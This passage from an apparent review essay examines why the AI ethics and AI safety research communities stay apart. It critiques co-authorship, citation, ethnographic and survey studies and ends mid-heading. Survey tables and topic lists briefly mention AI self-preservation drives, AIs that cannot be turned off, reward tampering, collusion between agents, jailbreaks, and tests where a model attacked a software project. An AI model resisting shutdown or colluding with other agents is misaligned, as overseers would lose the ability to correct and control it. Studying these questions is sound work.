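| Anyone, from C | 0.01% × 40 years | 1.5 days |
| Majority claimant, from B | 5% × 0.05 years | 0.9 days |

Minority claimants now have the strongest complaint. C ranks below A, despite having by far the largest total, because that total is made up of small expected losses to 50 million people. But contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or their actual outcomes. If C occurred, each victim would lose 40 healthy years and so have a much stronger complaint than anyone could make about a false accusation.

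Much of the disagreement over rights is about scope. A court decides whether the benefits office may treat claimants this way, while a finance ministry decides where to spend its next million. The office could reset its software without taking anyone away from research on C, so a person can demand the reset and still think C is the larger danger.

The two concerns conflict only when helping one set of people means failing another. Suppose the software saves enough money to pay for research that would cut C's probability by 1%. This would save 2,000 healthy years and lose 350, so someone who goes by totals would keep the software running. Someone who believes the state may not knowingly make false accusations to make other people safer would turn it off, even if she accepted every number. HSE's framework combines both approaches, giving more weight to fairness to individuals for the highest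 risks and to the balance of costs and benefits for lower ones, but it gives no figure for how many false accusations a safer future would justify.

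## How often the communities cite and work with each other

People who measure risks differently could still compare their reasoning by reading one another's papers or working together. Two studies have measured how often researchers in AI ethics and AI safety do this. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, maps which researchers write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers by how they deal with the other field. Both studies report a wide gap, although their most striking figures overstate it. Neither study can explain why the gap exists. The best evidence on that so far comes from fieldwork, in which researchers interview or observe members of a community.

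### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover language technology, and three specialise in the ethics or security of AI. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The number of these papers published each year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

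Each paper's label depends on its keywords:

score = safety keywords found / (safety keywords found + ethics keywords found)

A paper that scores 1 is a safety paper, one that scores 0 is an ethics paper, and anything in between is mixed. Authors get their labels the same way, based on all their papers combined.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
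| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The co-authorship network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who have written a paper together. According to Roytburg and Miller, 83.1% of the links join people in the same field. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers have 68.2%. If the two fields were about the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of all links would fall within a field.

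### Problems with the 83.1%

These three percentages fit together only if the network has two groups and no mixed authors. For every collaboration between the fields, the safety side has 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 collaborations within its own field, and the ethics side has 0.682/0.318 = 2.14. So

share within a field = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

That leaves no room for a third group, although 51% of the authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left the mixed authors out, because the figure would then be 100%. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never have written a paper together, since the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the closer field. If so, many of the collaborators they describe as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" were mixed.

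A second problem is that co-authors partly share their labels because the labels come from the papers they wrote together. Suppose four people write two safety papers together and nothing else in the collection. All four are then labelled safety authors, and the six links between them all count as collaboration within a field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, and the real figure was significantly higher than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it, so the test would come out significant even if people had no preference for their own field. A better test would take each pair of co-authors and label them using only the papers they did not write together.

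The ethics and safety labels are rough because they still came from keywords, although the language model selected the papers. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "AI governance" are on the ethics list. A study of racial bias that mentions validation can therefore count as mixed, and so can a paper on governing catastrophic risks. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the false positive rate was 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords.

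### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. They counted how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected authors. They then compared the result with two kinds of random network, one that keeps each person's co-authors but shuffles the safety and ethics labels, and another that keeps each person's number of co-authors but rewires the links.

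| Chains that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1%, about 46 people, carry 58.0% of the chains. They would carry 52.9% even if the ethics and safety labels were meaningless. They are bridges mostly because they have a great many co-authors, and they connect almost everyone to almost everyone else. The division between ethics and safety adds about five percentage points.

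Roytburg and Miller call the connections extremely fragile because the share of chains running through the top 1% of authors falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% has fewer than 100 members, so the share must fall to zero, as it also does in both random networks. After 200 removals, the remaining members of the top 5% still carry 50.8% of the chains, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with rewired links. Better evidence for fragility is that removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations within a field from 83.1% to 90.7%. Prolific authors do seem to cross between the fields more often than others. But 400 people are almost a tenth of the network, more than the "handful of critical brokers" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

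The distances between researchers tell a similar story. This table shows how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length can connect.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of cross-field pairs would be within five steps of each other, 4.6 points more than the actual 16.9%. Same-field pairs are also below the shuffled figure, averaging 19.3%. Authors who stick to one topic are less connected than average, whichever field the other author is in, and this accounts for nearly half of the 4.6-point gap. An ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

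The separation is clearest at short range. Within three steps, cross-field pairs are a little over half as likely to be connected as pairs in the same field. By seven steps, the difference is no longer statistically significant. A newcomer to AI ethics would probably not know anyone who knows a safety researcher well, but could still be connected to one through a longer chain of people.

The large number of mixed authors also suggests that the fields are not sealed off from each other. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, so many of these authors probably wrote about ethics in one paper and safety in another. They don't necessarily belong to both communities, however. About a third of the papers come from language technology venues and another 44% from general machine learning conferences, but only 21% from AIES and FAccT. Someone who studies jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)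 one year and gender bias the next might be a language researcher who doesn't consider herself part of either community. The study therefore measures collaboration between topics better than collaboration between communities. It also excludes preprints, which are a large part of what AI safety researchers write.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields cover many of the same themes. Their data can't establish this because it doesn't cover what the researchers they studied believe or who pays them. Heart specialists also write mostly with each other, and people don't take this as a sign of a split in medicine. To know whether the gap in AI is unusually wide, a researcher would need to compare it with the gap between two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well.

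Roytburg and Miller think two arguments underlie the gap. One is the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The other, which they call the scoping argument, comes from engineers, who find it hard to turn calls for justice or inclusivity into changes to a model. If the scoping argument explains much of the gap, the gap is partly institutional, because it results from the tools each side has. It could narrow if ethicists and engineers developed methods together. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, a benchmark that a model can pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating groups fairly.

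### What papers contain about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their papers in a way that fits the communities better. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers that AIES and FAccT published from 2018 until July 2025. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection, supplemented with work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. The result depends on which laboratories and researchers they included, but a stray keyword can't put a paper in the wrong field.

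A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score of 3 or 4 as high, which gives four combinations of high and low scores.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
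|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

All but 163 of the papers (95.4%) are disengaged from each other's field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing.

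The name "disengagement" is misleading because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores only record that a paper does not engage. Someone writing about how to make an image classifier more reliable has no particular reason to discuss police use of facial recognition, so leaving it out is not a refusal. The 95.4% shows how rarely the two fields discuss each other in print, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

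Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Among papers that mentioned the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers confronted it, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. One reason may be that ethicists are angrier, because they often believe that the other side takes money and attention away from people who are already suffering. Where people publish probably matters too. FAccT accepts essays and social criticism, whereas a technical paper from a safety laboratory has little room to attack another discipline. Safety researchers can criticise AI ethics on web forums and social media, which the collection leaves out. There were only 32 confrontational papers in all, too few to support strong conclusions about the difference.

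### Shared and separate problems

One of the researchers also sorted the papers by hand according to the risks and remedies they discuss.

| | Mostly in AI ethics | Mostly in AI safety | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Racial disparity, decisions that people can't contest, data collected without consent | Unsafe exploration by learning agents, tampering with reward signals, collusion between AI agents | Opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use |
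| Remedies | Participation by affected people, fairness across combined categories such as race and gender, institutional transparency | Tracing the circuits inside a model, monitoring its written reasoning | Learning human values, auditing, protecting privacy, explaining decisions |

AI ethics and AI safety researchers sometimes study the same topic but ask different questions about it. Both study "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Ethicists tend to ask who is accountable for what such a model does, while safety researchers tend to ask how criminals might misuse it. Ethicists trace training data to find out whether it is stolen or abusive, and safety researchers trace it to learn what a model has memorised. These are differences in scope, and a single study of where a model's data came from could serve both groups.

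Papers that engage with the other field are more likely to discuss values. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. The bridging papers apply a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. The confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine. A fifth of the disengaged papers are about engineering robust systems, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers are.

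The fields argue over values but ignore each other when they could share techniques, even though those techniques interact. One paper in the collection found that methods for reducing toxic language could bias a model against marginalised groups. Another proved that a learning system that must be both robust and private is harder to build than one that must be only robust or only private. A safety team could therefore make a fairness problem worse without noticing, and a fairness team could do the same to a safety problem.

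Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then recorded the position that the 163 engaged papers took on each risk or remedy they discussed. Of 1,254 recorded positions, 71% were endorsements and 26% were endorsements with conditions. Only 1.4%, or about 17, contested the risk or remedy. There were more confrontational papers than contested positions, which suggests that even these papers rarely deny a particular danger and object more to how the other side describes or prioritises it. The figure might also be low partly because the model tends to classify hostile arguments as conditional endorsements.

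### How far to trust machine coding

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores on 272 papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because more than nine papers in ten are disengaged, so two coders could agree perfectly by marking every paper disengaged without reading it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The initial kappas were mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that rise may reflect better judgement, but the later figures are no longer an independent check.

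The check also covered only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers that the model had first called disengaged. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 missed papers. Missing that many would hardly affect the finding that engagement is rare, but it would matter a great deal for comparisons among the 163. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that nobody independently checked the positions that GPT-6.1 Sol recorded or the sorting of risks and remedies by hand.

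### The two missing communities

Neither study includes public health or impact assessment. Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics keywords contains "algorithmic impact assessments" and "AI in healthcare", so an assessor or epidemiologist who published at one of the conferences would count as an ethicist. Researchers could add public health fairly easily by collecting papers on AI from medical journals. Impact assessment would be harder to add because assessors mostly write reports for an authority, and a report on a city's welfare software, for example, may cite no research and have no named author. The publication data therefore can't help determine whether Abbott's theory or cultural theory better explains relations between AI ethicists and impact assessors.

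The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that gathers risks from dozens of published frameworks and sorts them into common categories, from discrimination to failures of AI systems. When the database first appeared, no framework in it covered every category, so a government that relied on a single framework would overlook some risks that other experts had already described. But the database only records that somebody has written about a risk, so it does not show whether the people behind the different frameworks had read one another's work.

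### More than two camps

Both publication studies assume there are two sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they do so for practical reasons. The assumption affects the results, because a method with only two labels can't identify a third group.

Bristow and colleagues think it is wrong to assume there are two camps. They describe "ethics" and "alignment" as stereotypes of groups that overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people. Those left out include computer security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, people outside rich countries, and supporters of "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Bristow and colleagues also list nine questions that divide opinion on AI, such as whether companies' power over it is undemocratic and whether recent progress is a real leap in capability. If each question had only two answers, there would be 2⁹ = 512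 possible combinations. Dividing people into two camps would be accurate only if most held one of two combinations, and Bristow and colleagues point to many people who hold neither.

They worry that the stereotypes could become true. Political scientists call it ideological sorting when opinions on separate questions line up into two opposed packages. In a highly sorted community, a person's view on one question predicts their views on all the others, and few people are left who can explain each side to the other. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.

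Common terms add to the problem. Calling discrimination a "short-term" issue implies that it will soon end and that the people working on it are short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest does not threaten the safety of the person arrested. Calling only one side "ethics" is also misleading, because concern for future generations is an ethical position too.

The evidence that the binary is false consists mostly of examples, and readers can't check all of it. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and didn't name the people who had commented on drafts because the topic was too sensitive. That precaution is a sign that the hostility was real in 2024, however inaccurate the stereotypes were. The mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network somewhat support the argument against the binary. A stronger test would be to ask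 several hundred people all nine questions and use a statistical procedure to find the number of clusters, instead of assuming there are two.

### Fieldwork on AI safety

Counting papers can show that two groups are separate, but not why. Ahmed and colleagues look for the reason in the AI safety community's everyday practices, from web forums to prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. Their ethnography begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums.

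Each of these practices could exclude outsiders, though none is meant to. An author who posts a paper on a forum gets quick comments from people who already share her premises, but never hears from the critics who would have reviewed it for FAccT. Forecasting gives members a common set of questions, such as what year AI will match human abilities, and someone who thinks that question makes no sense has little to add. The sponsor of a prize chooses the problem and judges the answers, so an ethicist who entered would have to accept the sponsor's account of what is wrong.

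Transformer suggests that by working outside universities, these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Strict peer review by strangers is slow and often conservative, but it also forces authors to persuade people who don't already agree with them.

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, put a great deal of money into the community. The exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund closed. In their ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterwards, so its beliefs evidently didn't depend on that one donor. But other large donors remained, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had stopped giving too.

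The ethnography can reveal how one community's practices work, but not whether they are unusual, because the researchers deliberately left parallel communities out. Its venue is also not quite neutral. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power. Hendrix (2024) introduces the issue in a podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The issue's editors argue that a small group of industrialists limits what can be said in mainstream computer science. In the same year, the journal published *The TESCREAL bundle*, which attacks the ideological roots of existential risk research. Readers may want to compare the ethnography with what insiders say, though the venue is no reason to reject it.

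*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The first question on its standard list is whether there will be a human-level AI, meaning a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. A sociologist would be more likely to ask how the expert came to think about that possibility. Insider interviews are good for recording how members reason once they accept the frame, while the work of Ahmed and colleagues is more useful for understanding how people come to accept it. Neither approach can show whether the experts are right. Ahmed's group has also begun to study how alignment researchers do their daily work, according to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP).

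*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, is more sympathetic. It applies Eyal's idea of a space between fields to AI safety and combines three studies. The first finds that technical experiments, such as stress tests and small-scale models of a larger problem, make speculative dangers tangible. UK AISI's replays of the attack on a software project would fit this description. The second maps collaborations and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. The third uses job advertisements to examine how organisations describe the right candidate when the work is still undefined.

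The paper argues that these ambiguities are useful rather than signs of immaturity or deception. People from universities, companies, charities and governments can cooperate because AI safety has no fixed definition. That would explain why the community is open to people from so many kinds of employer but has so little contact with AI ethics. A computer scientist can move from a university to a company and keep working on the same question, but to join AI ethics she would have to change both her question and what she accepts as an answer.

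### Disagreements about evidence

*Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), by Jessica Bo and colleagues, is the only fieldwork that covers both fields. They surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as interviews, experiments and surveys. The sample included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 people in governance and 10 in philosophy and related areas. These labels don't correspond exactly to safety and ethics. Of the 93 people, 77 said they worked in more than one area, which further supports Bristow and colleagues.

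Participants rated four scenarios, including biased decisions by people who rely on AI, the loss of human skills, and human extinction. Participants from different disciplines largely agreed on how severe the risks were. They rated both biased decisions and extinction as high risks, but only biased decisions as imminent. Governance researchers thought the scenarios overall were more imminent than other participants did.

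They disagreed more about method. Participants rated how useful it would be to study each scenario with human subjects and how useful it would be to use other methods, such as automated tests. Bo and colleagues modelled the difference between the two ratings as

advantage of human research = 0.74 − 0.38L − 0.33F − 0.32T − 0.24G

Here L is 1 for a low-risk scenario, F is 1 for a future one, T is 1 for a technical researcher, and G is 1 for someone who works in governance. Each is otherwise 0. The governance effect was not statistically significant. For a serious, current risk such as biased decisions, sociotechnical researchers prefer human research by 0.74 points and technical researchers by 0.42. For extinction, sociotechnical researchers prefer it by 0.41 points and technical researchers by only 0.09.

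This pattern fits Knorr Cetina's idea of epistemic cultures, since people disagreed about the evidence even though they largely agreed about the dangers. Technical researchers also reported significantly less collaboration with other disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

The interviews suggest how such preferences pass from one generation to the next. One student said their supervisor cared only about improving on benchmarks and reaching AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Another person's mentors opposed any work with human subjects.

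The publication studies could misclassify researchers like this student. Anyone who classified the thesis by its text would call it technical and disengaged, although the student cares about social questions. The gap between the student's beliefs and publications is institutional, since it would disappear with a different supervisor. Nobody knows how common such gaps are. In the survey, people rated effects on their careers and publications as fairly minor obstacles, at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4.

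Time and money were bigger obstacles, with average ratings of 2.6 and 2.3. One participant said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI. Given that difference in cost, a young researcher with no philosophical objection to interviews might still choose benchmarks. Colleagues would see only the benchmarks, and could conclude that she thinks people's experience doesn't matter.

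Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the two fields together. People who dislike the other field would tend to stay away, so the agreement about severity may be much weaker elsewhere. Even in this sample, one participant said that "the safety groups have money and presence". The researchers have all studied human subjects, and they conclude that the field needs more such studies. They may well be right, but Abbott's theory also predicts this kind of conclusion.

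### The lack of fieldwork on AI ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is little comparable research on the AI ethics community, so outsiders can read about how AI safety recruits students, awards prizes and circulates ideas, but much less about how AI ethics does the same. This could easily create the impression that people in AI safety hold their beliefs because of social pressure, while people in AI ethics simply look at the facts.

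An ethnographer could correct the imbalance by observing FAccT's review process and asking which papers reviewers reject as too technical or too friendly to industry. She could also interview doctoral students about the opinions they keep to themselves, and follow a foundation's grants to see whether applicants change their topics to suit it. Some students in AI ethics may be hiding an interest in extinction from their supervisors, as the student in a technical department hid an interest in social questions, but nobody has studied this yet.

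## Surveys and experiments on who fears what

Finding out whether people's fears vary with their values, training or employer requires asking many people the same questions, rather than following one community closely as an ethnographer does. Researchers have run such surveys since about 1990, mostly on pollution, chemicals and nuclear power. Surveys of AI researchers are newer. Two experiments, one on judges and one on people reading headlines, also provide evidence about causes, which surveys seldom can.

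### How much values explain

Karl Dake and Aaron Wildavsky published the first statistical tests of cultural theory, using surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. Kahan notes that the questionnaire was not designed for this purpose, so Dake built his measures of values from the political questions it happened to contain. The results broadly matched the theory. According to the summary in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996), people with egalitarian values rated technological and environmental risks higher, hierarchists worried about social deviance, and individualists about economic trouble. These associations were statistically significant but not strong.

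Significance only means that an association is unlikely to be a fluke. Researchers usually express its strength as the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation r:

share of variance explained = r²

In their own survey, Marris and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.34 between values and fear, so values accounted for at most about 11% of the variation in fear. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 means that 61% of people who are more egalitarian than average are also more worried than average, compared with 50% if values made no difference.

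Their main survey asked 131 residents of Norwich, in England, to rate 13 dangers, from sunbathing to nuclear power, in five ways, such as how many people each one kills and how acceptable it is. Comparing these ratings with four worldviews produced 260 correlations, of which 77 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 13. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because the correlations are not independent. For example, the dangers that people thought killed the most were also the ones they thought injured the most. The team's advance predictions are more impressive evidence, since 18 of the 25 were correct. Four results were the opposite of what was predicted. Cultural theorists expected individualists to fear war because it disrupts trade, but individualists were less worried about it than other people.

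The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had found similarly weak results and concluded that cultural theory explains only a very minor share of the differences in perceived risk. A rival approach asks about features of the danger itself, such as how much people dread it and whether they choose to be exposed to it, and it seemed to explain much more. In Norwich, nine such features explained as much as 50% of the variance in perceived risk for some dangers, while worldviews explained 14% at most. Marris and colleagues reply that dread is practically another name for perceived risk, whereas their worldview questions did not mention risk, health, technology or the environment. This is a good reply, because dread explains very little about perceived risk if the two are nearly the same thing.

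The theory did worse at sorting people into types. Only 14% of the Norwich respondents scored above the midpoint on exactly one worldview, and most of the rest held a mixture. The team also questioned 70 members of three local organisations, who were sometimes easier to classify. By a looser test, 85% of those from a radical environmental network called the Greenhouse were clear egalitarians, but only 22% of adult volunteers with the Scouts were clear hierarchists. The two groups differed significantly on nine of the 13 dangers, but many of the environmentalists had presumably joined because they were already worried.

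The third organisation was a chamber of commerce that helped people start businesses. Some of its members had lost jobs in large hierarchical institutions such as the police. If people take on the outlook of each new setting, as Steve Rayner thought, these members should have been turning into individualists. The group showed no such tendency, which slightly favours Mary Douglas's view that outlooks are stable. But the group had only 19 members, and those who had changed occupation had done so recently.

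Communities can differ noticeably even when correlations across individuals are weak. Suppose that AI ethicists are on average two standard deviations more egalitarian than engineers, which would be a very large difference. A correlation of 0.34 would then predict a gap of 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 standard deviations in how much they fear some danger. That gap would be noticeable in a meeting, though many individuals would not fit the pattern. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, the study of American opinion on AI, cannot show how far apart the AI communities' values are.

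### Discipline and employer

Two surveys from the early 1990s are the closest precedents for the AI question, because they asked qualified people about dangers that specialists disputed and compared their answers by employer.

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw greater danger than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private laboratories.

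A survey can separate the influence of discipline from that of employer if it covers each discipline at each type of employer. Suppose life scientists rate a danger at 7 out of 10 at universities and 6 at companies, while physicists rate it at 5 at universities and 4 at companies. Employer then accounts for a difference of one point and discipline for two. A survey of only life scientists at universities and physicists at companies would show a three-point gap, but researchers could not tell how much of it came from discipline and how much from employer.

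The AI communities are rather like that second survey. Epidemiologists mostly work for health departments and universities, and AI companies employ many safety researchers but few epidemiologists. The most informative people to question would therefore be those whose employer is unusual for their field, such as ethicists on company teams, safety researchers at universities and epidemiologists at technology firms.

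In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed people within a single discipline, toxicology. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal experiments can predict a chemical's effects on people. AI safety researchers face a similar problem in judging whether a model's behaviour in a simulation predicts what it will do elsewhere. When the science leaves that much room for judgement, an employer's interests can influence researchers' conclusions even if everyone is honest.

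Neither survey shows that employers change people's minds. A toxicologist who already thought most chemicals were safe would have been more willing to work for a chemical company. To separate selection from socialisation, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs.

### What AI researchers believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for five of the statements are below. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

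| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

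The safety researchers disagreed with everyone else much more about whether people could turn off an advanced AI than about whether it might try to preserve itself. Many of the others accepted that it might try, but they were less sure that this would stop people from turning it off. If this pattern is real, the crux is more likely to be whether people could stop such a system than whether it would resist.

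But it appears that only seven safety researchers answered these questions, since every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example). The survey's categories also mix discipline with employer. A safety researcher at a company had to choose between "AI safety" and "industry", so Field's data can't be used to separate the two influences, which Barke and Jenkins-Smith were able to do.

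Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from the safety literature. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

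This would make the disagreement partly institutional, since a different reading list could reduce it. But the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variance, less than the highest figure for a worldview in Norwich. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers know the terms as part of their job.

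The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed opinions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information. Participants read for just five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text.

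The results of such surveys depend partly on who answers. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that a tenth replied. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If people who thought so were twice as likely to reply as others, the true figure among those invited would be 63%. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme, which also supported the survey, so they may not be typical of their field. A larger survey by AI Impacts questioned thousands of people who had published machine learning papers. As Field reports it, roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, but the survey did not measure how well they knew safety research.

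Field's survey also predates the 2026 tests in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and some people have probably changed their minds since. The newer survey by Jessica Bo and colleagues found broad agreement between disciplines about severity, but its participants came mainly from a conference meant to bring the fields together.

### Judges inside and outside their field

Experts with different values may also have seen different evidence, so a survey can't show whether their values distort their judgement. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, avoided this problem by giving participants the same legal cases and varying only one irrelevant detail. They recruited 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked them all to imagine they were judges.

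In one case, people had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve near the Mexican border, and the question was whether this broke a law against depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing illegally, and the other half that they were for workers building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information without knowing it was illegal. The recipient was either a centre that gave information on abortion services or a religious centre that counselled women against abortion.

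Politics strongly affected the public's verdicts. Among people with hierarchical and individualist values, 77% found that the migrants' helpers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the fence builders had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. Kahan and colleagues combined the two cases to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

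| Group | Effect of values (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The lawyers and judges showed no sign of the bias. The students' result is too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the public's figure. The judges' results fit a bias of zero about 20 times better than a bias of ten points, but only about three times better than a bias of five points, so a small bias remains possible.

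The same participants then rated dangers such as global warming and legal marijuana. On these, the judges and lawyers too were divided along cultural lines, with no sign that legal experience had protected them as it may have with statutes. Kahan and colleagues think that legal training and experience teach people to recognise which features of a case matter, much as experienced doctors recognise diseases. Selection could also contribute, if people who can't keep politics out of legal questions are less likely to become judges. The judges also knew that the study was about legal reasoning, so they may have been unusually careful.

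Applying this to AI requires deciding which questions fall within a person's expertise. An epidemiologist reading a study of chatbots and depression is working within their expertise, as is an engineer checking whether a test of a model is sound. Whether AI will escape human control this century may fall outside their expertise, as the question about global warming did for the judges. Kahan and colleagues adopt the view that experts develop their judgement by reviewing their successes and failures, and nobody has any to review for human extinction. Expertise in AI might therefore give little protection from group loyalty on that question, whether the expert is alarmed or dismissive. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not include any AI researchers.

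The lawyers agreed partly because they had learned to look for the same things, so their consensus does not prove they were right. If public health, impact assessment, AI ethics and existential risk research each teach people to look for different things, these communities could reach different conclusions even without political bias. Their disagreement would come from differences in training, which a questionnaire about values would not detect.

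### The distraction argument

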